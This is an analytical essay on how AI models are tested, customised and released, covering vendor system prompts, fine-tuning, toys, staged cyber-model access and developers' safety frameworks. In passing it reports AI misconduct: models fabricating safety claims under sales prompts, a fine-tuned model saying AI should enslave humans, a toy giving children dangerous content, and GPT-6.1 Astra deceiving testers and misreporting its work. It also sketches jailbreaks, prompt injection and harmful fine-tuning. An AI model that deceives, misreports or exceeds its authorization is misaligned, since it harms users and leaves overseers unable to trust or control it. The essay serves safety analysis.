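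Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring accounts and banning abusive users gave extra protection. But Hashim objected that no outsider had checked them, and that OpenAI had no obligation to wait until one had.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its system card why it launched before AISI could repeat its test. The reason may have been commercial haste or a failure to notice the configuration problem in time. Either way, a few more days would probably have been enough for AISI to try its original attack on a working version, though a proper search for new attacks would have taken longer.

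### The product maker's instructions

A company's instructions to sell its products can push a model toward conduct that a test without those instructions would not reveal. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models in 32 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each scenario, the model worked for a company whose more profitable products were also more likely to harm the customer, and the model's system prompt listed the profit margins.

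Petrova and Burden ran every scenario with five sets of instructions, for 160 combinations. The instructions ranged from a mild request for neutral help to the harshest set, which told the model that revenue was the only measure of success and added, "Do not include caveats that create purchase hesitation." Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the model protected the customer) to 10 (it complied fully with the harmful instructions). They called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

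| Model | Catastrophic failures, all scenarios | Catastrophic failures, healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

These rates are for the harshest instructions. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was perfectly safe. The most common problem was fabrication, such as describing a product as clinically tested without any basis.

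With neutral instructions, the average score was 1.08, close to the best possible. A developer that tested only that version would have concluded that all eight models were safe to put in a shop. The paper's title refers to another finding, that the models were no more reluctant when the possible harm was severe. Five of them complied more in the more dangerous scenarios. That could be partly because the dangerous scenarios differed in other ways. For example, many of the most serious risks were presumably medical, and most of the models did worst in healthcare.

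Bias is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 4.5's result, even though it was both the judge and one of the models tested. Petrova and Burden had people score 100 conversations, and their scores agreed closely with Claude's (a correlation of 0.84). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, judging related scenarios, also rated the Claude models higher, by about the same margin as Claude did.

The exact percentages are probably less reliable than the large differences between models. Petrova and Burden report that the harshest instructions increased harmful compliance by 504%, which would raise the average score from 1.08 to about 6.5. With an average that high, one would expect far more than 22% of conversations to score 7 or above, but 22% is the mean of the eight rates in the table.

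The scenarios were also simulated, all in English, and in some ways extreme. An AI model played the customer and tried to provoke bad behavior, and one shop sold a cleaner that mixed bleach with ammonia and acid. Few real companies would tell an assistant in writing to ignore everything except revenue, if only because the instruction could become evidence in court. But milder instructions sometimes led to bad behavior too. When instructions only suggested mentioning premium products when appropriate, Grok 4.1 wrote a sales pitch for a "natural insulin alternative" aimed at people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

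The leading developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. The more lasting result is that a developer's training can carry over into a product the developer has never seen, since two of the eight models almost always resisted. A developer can check this before release, without knowing who its customers will be, by adding a few ruthless system prompts to its tests.

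### Tools, data and computing time

If the tax company's assistant only answers questions, the worst it can do is give bad advice. If the company connects it to customers' email and tax records, it can also leak or delete them, or file a false return. An attacker might cause any of these by hiding instructions in a document the assistant will read, a technique known as prompt injection.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known prompt injections in the output of connectors, which link the model to outside services. This kind of test measures how well a model resists known attacks. It can't measure how much damage a new attack would do, because that depends on what the product maker allows the model to do. An assistant that can prepare a tax return but can't file it is much safer than one that can do both, even if the two are equally vulnerable to prompt injection.

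Product makers can also change when a model stops to ask for permission. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to follow a policy on which actions need the user's approval when it operates a computer, and companies that use the programming interface can write their own version. A company that processes thousands of invoices might write a looser policy to avoid approving each click, but it can't predict from OpenAI's results for a different policy how the model will behave under the looser one.

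Better tools can also make a model more capable than it appeared in testing. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because longer runs, extra training or different supporting software might improve them. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its narrow cyber tasks and 100 million for its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at those limits. A customer who uses more tokens might therefore get results that AISI did not see.

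Even the developer's own premium version can differ noticeably from the standard model. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power to work on several lines of thought in parallel. OpenAI generally applies the standard model's safety results to Pro, with separate tests where it thinks the difference could matter. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 fell short of the experts' 80%, not counting refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 improved on its predecessor by 1.4 percentage points and Pro by 8.3. Neither result was alarming by itself, and the biochemistry gains were well below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had set as its trigger for further investigation. But the gap between the two versions came only from extra computing power, which a product maker can often buy too.

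### Further training

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can undo safety training that no instruction would overcome. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They spent less than 20 cents training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. Training models on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, but by less.

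The second result matters more to our tax company, which isn't trying to build a malicious assistant. Its thousands of completed returns contain nothing dangerous, but training the model to process every return it receives may also make it less likely to refuse other requests.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When they asked the new model selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including assertions that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant it was supposed to be, as well as how to write insecure code.

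In a follow-up paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore a misaligned model's good behavior. A product maker that notices the problem may therefore be able to fix it with little extra training, but it probably won't notice if it tests only whether the assistant fills in tax forms correctly.

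None of these experiments measured how much safety a late-2026 model would lose from a company's routine fine-tuning, and platforms now have some defenses, such as Azure's safety evaluation of fine-tuned models. The developer's tests of dangerous knowledge remain a reasonable guide after light fine-tuning, since training on a few thousand tax returns won't change what a model knows about virology. But the tests of refusals need repeating, which the company could do in an afternoon by running the same set of harmful requests before and after the training.

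### Apple's models based on Gemini

Apple has gone much further than fine-tuning. In a joint statement with Google in January 2026, it announced a multi-year arrangement to base its next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple's new models would power a more personal version of Siri, the assistant on its phones and computers.

Apple described the resulting five models in June. Two run on Apple's devices. The smaller has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on Private Cloud Compute, a system designed so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or see users' data. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require tools. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, where Apple says the same privacy guarantees apply.

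These models differ from Gemini itself. Apple's AI vice president described them as "distillation-based", according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Apple also did its own post-training and compressed the models to fit its hardware. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said the amount of Google Assistant in the new Siri was "none", according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Siri also does not use the systems through which Google serves Gemini to its customers, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*.

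This separation is good for privacy, but it means that Google's safety work may not carry over. Any filters and monitoring that Google runs on its own Gemini service presumably don't cover Siri. A distilled model may pick up some of the original's refusals, but only testing can show how many. Google's published evaluations of Gemini therefore describe a model that Apple's models were derived from, not Apple's models themselves. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card on which developers would state whether another model supplied training data or feedback. The proposal is for models whose weights anyone can download, but the information would be just as useful for Apple's models.

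Apple tests the derived models itself. It has a list of sensitive topics, separate guardrail models for different languages, and human red-teamers whose work native speakers refine. Testing in many languages is valuable because a refusal that works in English may fail in Turkish or Thai. But Apple's June account contains no safety scores, no dangerous-capability results, and no sign that an external evaluator tested the models. It is much more precise about quality, reporting, for example, that Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer to its predecessor's on 64.7% of text prompts and the predecessor's on 8.7%. Apple promised a technical report with updated evaluations for later in the summer.

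Neither the joint statement nor Apple's account mentions Google testing the finished models. Google is more explicit about Gemma 4, a family of open models that it built itself. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), these undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Google may well have privately run similar checks for Apple, since a dangerous model built on Gemini would embarrass it, but customers can't learn what any such checks found.

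*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) lists an outside review of a different part of the system, an Ernst & Young report on the controls over how Apple sets up Private Cloud Compute. The report covers the year to April 30, 2026, before Apple announced the new models. More importantly, an audit of such controls can't show whether Siri will give a teenager dangerous advice.

The missing results matter more for some models than for others. A 3-billion-parameter model on a phone is unlikely to give experts useful help with a biological weapon, so a long evaluation of that risk might waste time. AFM 3 Cloud Pro deserves more attention because it can use tools and probably has the most knowledge. Apple also lets app developers build on some of its models, subject to rules on acceptable use. For users of those apps, two companies, Apple and the developer, come between the product and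 Google's original tests.

MacDailyNews' *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026) reports that Apple released the new assistant, Siri AI, in September 2026 as part of iOS 27. Pritchard's *Gemini-Powered Siri* (2026) reports that the release excluded the EU. By November, some owners were complaining that the assistant struggled with lists and smart home commands, according to Stinson's *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (2026). Such complaints will give Apple a strong reason to improve reliability, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the models' safeguards work, because most people never try to get past them.

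### Toys and other unexpected users

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it respond to a sample of recent real conversations between people and an earlier model. This is a sensible way to predict how a new model will behave in ChatGPT. But ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13, so the test is a poor way to predict how the model will behave in a toy such as a teddy bear.

In late 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys for its annual report *Trouble in Toyland*. The worst was Kumma, a talking bear made by FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches around the house and explained how to light a match. It also discussed sexual topics in explicit detail. Its safeguards weakened over longer conversations, much as Bing's chatbot had become erratic in long sessions almost three years earlier.

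Not all of this would have counted as failure in any test of GPT-4o alone. The model should tell an adult where people usually keep matches, but the same answer is dangerous for a four-year-old, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two unless the product maker specifies who is using the product. The sexual conversations are harder to excuse because a developer that sells a general model to toy makers can easily foresee that children will talk to it.

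After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and began a safety audit, but the bear was back on sale within weeks. OpenAI could act quickly because the model ran on its own servers, where it could refuse FoloToy's requests. If FoloToy had used a model with downloadable weights, no developer could have cut off its access this way. But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had bought and tested the toy, so the effective safety evaluation took place after children could already own one.

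PIRG's tests show that a toy maker could put a general model in a children's product without adequate safeguards. They don't measure how often a child would hear something harmful, because PIRG tested only a handful of toys and its testers deliberately raised dangerous topics. In April 2026, US Congressman Blake Moore introduced a bill to ban AI chatbots in children's toys. Transformer reported that critics objected that the bill would also cut off educational tools.

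### When the product is safer than the model

Product makers can also make a model safer. The tax company knows what its assistant is for, so it can block any conversation about pathogens or explosives without inconveniencing its customers. OpenAI can't do that, since some of its users are biologists and mining engineers. A toy maker could go further and limit its bear to stories and songs that an adult has approved, though children might enjoy it less.

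How much protection a company gets from narrowing a model's use depends heavily on how it does so. The easiest way is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to discuss only taxes, for example. This stops most accidental misuse, but a jailbreak that defeats the developer's safety training will probably defeat the added instruction too. A separate filter is stronger because an attacker has to get past both the model and the filter. In GPT-5.5's biology tests, the classifier caught serious failures that the model's own training had let through. Limiting the assistant's access is stronger still, because an assistant with no means of deleting records can't delete them even if a user persuades it to try.

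The product maker's choices can combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives harmful advice in 2% of risky conversations and the product maker adds a filter that catches 80% of those failures.

| Product | Risky conversations that end in harmful advice |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 2% |
| The model with the filter | 0.4% (0.02 × 0.2) |
| The model with aggressive sales instructions, which raise its failures to 20% | 20% |
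| The model with both the sales instructions and the filter | 4% (0.2 × 0.2) |

In the last row, the company has bought a good filter, but its product is still twice as dangerous as the model it started with. The company could truthfully advertise the filter as an extra layer of protection, and only a test of the finished product would reveal the increased danger.

Narrowing a product to a few topics also works best where the risk was low to begin with. Apple can't do this with Siri, because people expect to ask it anything. A coding assistant can't fix security flaws if the subject is blocked, and a company that blocked it would lose customers to one that didn't. General products like these reach the most people and leave more of the model's abilities exposed, so their makers have to rely more on the developer's safeguards or build equally good ones.

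The developer can still watch for misuse after launch if the product maker cooperates. OpenAI lets companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests. If someone uses the tax assistant to plan a cyberattack, the identifier lets OpenAI act against that person alone. Without it, OpenAI may see only suspicious traffic from the tax company's account, and would have to either tolerate that traffic or restrict a service that thousands of other people use.

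## Releasing first to selected partners

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and may release it to the public later. The developer can watch for misuse more easily if it knows every customer.

Whether releasing to partners first lengthens testing depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If it would have launched publicly right away, the partner stage adds weeks of experience with the model in real use. But the partner stage brings the first outside use forward if the developer would have kept the model inside the company until its safeguards were ready. Partners can also pay for the model in the meantime, which makes delaying the public launch cheaper.

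The developer first chooses partners, ideally based on how they would use the model and how well they can protect it. Contracts then set the permitted uses, the security measures and how long the developer keeps records of the traffic. The developer monitors that traffic, and the partners report what they find. The developer then widens access, keeps it narrow or ends it. The first stage is more of a preview than a test if the developer has already set the public launch date.

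### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a program to use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in critical software. Anthropic believed the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the program a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

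The eleven outside launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

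Partners could scan their own systems and open-source software, and simulate attacks on their defenses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. While trusted users tried the model, the company planned to test new safeguards with the public on a less dangerous Opus model, and later use them on models as capable as Mythos.

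Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

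People now took longer to verify, report and fix flaws than it took to find them. According to WaveSpeedAI's company blog, 1,596 flaws had been disclosed to maintainers by May 22, and the maintainers had patched only 97 of them, or about 6%. If that is right, the program showed how slowly maintainers can act on the flaws reported to them, which no laboratory test of the model could have measured.

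On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It said in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic launched a Mythos-class model for everyone, with safeguards it called robust enough.

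The launch was already planned by May 28, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making "swift progress" on safeguards. Perhaps the company finished the safeguards in the first week of June, or the June 2 announcement was out of date when it appeared. Either way, it's hard to believe Anthropic was waiting for evidence from the 150 new partners, who had barely started.

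### One model, two products

The new model came out on June 9 in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but the older Opus 4.8 answered instead when Fable 5's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners.

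| Date in 2026 | Available to everyone | Available to selected users |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | – | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organizations |
| June 2 | – | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for users of Mythos Preview |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for some US organizations |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, by application |

Before the June launch, outsiders who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable's filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. AISI made progress toward one in a brief test. Three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

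Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. On July 1, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that a new filter blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

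With Fable and Mythos, staged release became a lasting division between users of the same model. By November, organizations could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams apply through a program with three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

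| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Default user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, checking and ranking flaws | Organizations and individuals | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks. It reviews Specialized applications jointly with the US government. Red Team applicants must provide evidence such as security certifications or past test reports, and must attest that they carry out background checks and control outgoing network traffic. An attestation is only the applicant's word, so the requirements give weaker protection than their number suggests. As with Fable 5.2, Anthropic normally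 retains customers' data, with exemptions for some organizations.

Some customers can also benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described security products in which the model runs in the background and the user receives only a result, such as a suggested patch. The tax-software company from earlier sections could scan its code this way without its employees being able to ask the model to write an attack. This removes the easiest way to misuse the model, although an attacker might still hide instructions in the code it scans.

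### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Transformer judged the model about as capable as Mythos Preview at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly less. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse worrying cyber requests and allowed them only for people it had vetted under a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. That week, OpenAI said it would give Microsoft its most capable models through the program. Microsoft was already a Glasswing partner, so it could use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to defend its software.

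OpenAI soon had restricted models of its own. On April 30 it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security blog. A week later it gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams, according to The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an article with an AI model in its byline.

By November OpenAI and Anthropic each sold a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users. They had differed mainly in the order of release. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public before it offered the cyber version, while Anthropic gave selected partners nine weeks with Mythos Preview before releasing any Mythos-class model publicly. Nine weeks is more than twice the 20 business days that evaluators use as a guideline. But Fable 5 was a newer model, so not all of the partners' experience applied to it.

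### What each strategy assumes

A restricted release is safe only if attackers can't get access to the model. Anthropic could test this by hiring outsiders to apply under false identities or break into a partner's account, and could publish how often they succeed.

The benefits of releasing a model first to selected partners depend on whether defenders fix their software before similar models spread. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The best measure of whether the head start was useful would be the share of serious flaws that maintainers had fixed by the time a comparable model appeared. The share reported in late May was 6%, which is not encouraging, though maintainers may have had little time to work on many of those flaws.

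A public release with safeguards relies on filters to stop most attackers and on monitoring to catch the rest before they do serious harm. An independent team would have to attack the exact launch configuration to check the filters. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without that evidence from AISI, which had broken an earlier version in six hours. The developer could check the monitoring by letting testers open ordinary accounts and misuse the model in agreed ways, then measuring how long it takes to notice them.

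Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so since releasing Fable 5 it has tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect them quickly. Limiting access to selected partners gave Anthropic time to prepare these safeguards but could not replace them for long, because it expects hundreds of thousands of organizations to need the best cyber tools and had admitted about 200 by June.

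Mistakes are easier to contain in a small release. The developer can cut off a partner that misuses the model, whereas a jailbreak that works on a public model can spread to thousands of accounts in a day. However, a small release also means that a hospital outside the program has to defend itself against cyberattacks with weaker tools.

### Objections to exclusive access

The first partners to receive a model are real users, so a staged release is already a deployment. Glasswing's partners ran Mythos Preview at large scale on software that millions of people depend on. I think this objection is right, so a developer should finish its dangerous-capability tests before the first partner gets the model, and the evaluation window should end on that date. Otherwise a company could count nine weeks of customer use as pre-release evaluation.

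Exclusive access also tends to favor companies that already do business with the developer. All three cloud platforms that sell Claude were launch partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so a model that their smaller competitors can't use may help them win customers. One counterargument is that a developer trying to protect the most people would start with companies like these anyway, because so much of the world runs on their software. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the start, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security. The case for favoring large companies weakens as the most urgent flaws get fixed.

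The complaint about nationality has been harder to resolve. In April, central banks and intelligence agencies outside the US worried that they were at a disadvantage, according to Transformer. The June expansion helped, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. But Mythos 5.1 went only to US organizations at first. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised to work with the US government on extending access to partners abroad. When a government helps choose the recipients, its allies can lose access for reasons unrelated to how well they would protect the model.

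Sam Altman called the restriction "fear-based marketing" and compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100m." Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, which began restricting its own cyber models within weeks. Anthropic's warning also had a factual basis, since maintainers confirmed and patched the flaws that the company described in detail.

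Still, scarcity can be good publicity even when the danger is real, and free usage worth $100 million can also win customers. Current prices give little sign that Anthropic profits from exclusivity. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the restricted model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5.2. Anthropic could have answered Altman better by publishing, in April, a measurable standard that the safeguards had to meet before general release. It promised only that they would be strong enough to prevent misuse reliably.

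People outside the selected group can also gain access through leaks. Before the April launch, a misconfigured website system exposed a draft announcement of Mythos, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The model itself was not exposed. Later in April, Transformer's Shakeel Hashim mentioned another "Mythos leak", without explaining what had leaked, and concluded that Anthropic's security did not seem good enough to protect dangerous capabilities.

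Each new partner gives intruders another way to reach the model. Suppose every organization has a 0.5% chance of letting an intruder use the model during the first stage, and these chances are independent. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 22% (1 − 0.995^50). With 200, it is about 63%. Strict security requirements lower the risk for each partner. A developer that notices an intruder can also cut off the account, but it can't cut off access to stolen weights.

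### What partners notice and what they miss

Partners can try a model on systems that the developer has never seen. When the payments company Stripe tested Fable 5 before launch, it had the model migrate a codebase of 50 million lines. A developer can't easily recreate such a system, with its years of undocumented shortcuts.

Customers are also good at noticing when safeguards block legitimate work. After complaints about Fable 5, Anthropic changed its cybersecurity filters so that they would interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws but not to develop exploits for them. The new biology filters blocked 85% fewer harmless requests about medicine and elementary biology. More than 100 customers also helped Anthropic design the system that lets them keep safety-monitoring data in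 their own cloud storage.

Vetted partners are much less useful for finding out what criminals would do. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would try to use the model for a serious attack. A random group of 10,000 users would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9999^10,000). A vetted group of the same size should be very unlikely to include one, and better vetting lowers that chance further, so the first stage reveals less about malicious use.

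The Glasswing partners were also in a poor position to test Fable's filters, because they had permission to do the kind of work the filters block. This may be why nine weeks of restricted use did not prevent the dispute over a jailbreak three days after the public launch. Security companies were unlikely to discover much about biological misuse or how the model responds to lonely teenagers.

Restricted access also makes some outside checks harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because it was not public. Selected evaluators such as AISI could test it, but other researchers had to trust the results that Anthropic and its chosen testers published.

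A developer could fill part of this gap by adding a stage between the release to vetted partners and the general release. It would give the filtered model to a few thousand randomly chosen ordinary customers and pay skilled attackers to join them, without telling the monitoring team which accounts belonged to the attackers.

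## When developers delay, cancel or rush a release

Evaluators, partners and selected users can advise a developer to wait, but the developer usually makes the final decision. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled a model it had planned to release the next month. Two months later Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Developers can therefore put safety ahead of a launch date, though holding back a bad model may also protect their sales.

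### Who can stop a launch

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide. A committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, can overrule them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published terms that allow this committee to halt a release even if the framework's thresholds would permit it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, so lost sales should matter less to it. At the time, however, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

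Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision on a release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the company's trust before going ahead. The trust can elect a majority of the directors, and the directors can replace the chief executive. This gives the trust power over the company's direction, but using that power would be a slow way to stop a single launch.

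Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no comparable board of its own. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reaches a dangerous capability level, a governance body inside Google has to approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. Most frameworks did not make clear who had the final say or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

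The scores reflect what the companies' documents committed them to in 2025, not how the companies behaved. Vague wording lets a cautious executive stop a launch that the thresholds would permit, but it also lets a hurried executive go ahead. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive helps make the launch decision and is also responsible for revenue.

### What the frameworks allow when rivals move

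The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed the company to consider competitors' actions when setting its own safeguards. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a rival had already developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. To adjust its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

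The argument works best for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a second model with the same abilities and safeguards may add little danger. The argument works badly for accidents, because each developer's model can go wrong independently, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make the developer's own model safer. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

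Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, a second could relax its own in response, and the first could then cite the second's weaker safeguards as justification.

Anthropic's original policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons.

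The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to the most likely ways of misusing it. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter, and would probably require that even well-funded attackers were unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or benefit from stealing it. Anthropic aims to follow the recommendations when it can be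 confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it won't commit to following them alone.

The research organization GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost.

The revision matters most when Anthropic wants to launch a model before its safeguards are adequate. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have told an impatient partner or investor that it had publicly promised to wait. Now it has to justify each delay to people who can reply that OpenAI isn't waiting. But a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false confidence, and Anthropic has at least told them not to rely on it.

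### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had come out on September 3, and OpenAI planned to use the new model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, for demanding tasks that would need less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on September 28, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), and OpenAI later confirmed it to Reuters.

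The model was better than its predecessor in some ways, such as being less prone to "laziness", but in tests it was more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorized and for reporting its work. OpenAI decided to focus on making its next models safer instead of fixing this one for release. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear from Stanciuc's article whether the safety staff, the company's leaders or the board's committee made it.

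OpenAI canceled the model shortly before its developer conference in San Francisco. Companies usually want to show a new flagship model at such an event, so the timing suggests that a commercial deadline did not determine OpenAI's decision.

The reasons for the cancellation also made commercial sense. A business that lets an agent work on its code for hours needs to know what the agent did, and an agent that exceeds its authorization could delete the wrong files. Paying customers notice such faults. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra protections even though the model had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which is a danger mainly to people other than its customers. Both decisions are compatible with OpenAI's framework, but they also fit a pattern in which developers find it easier to stop a launch when the flaw would hurt their own customers.

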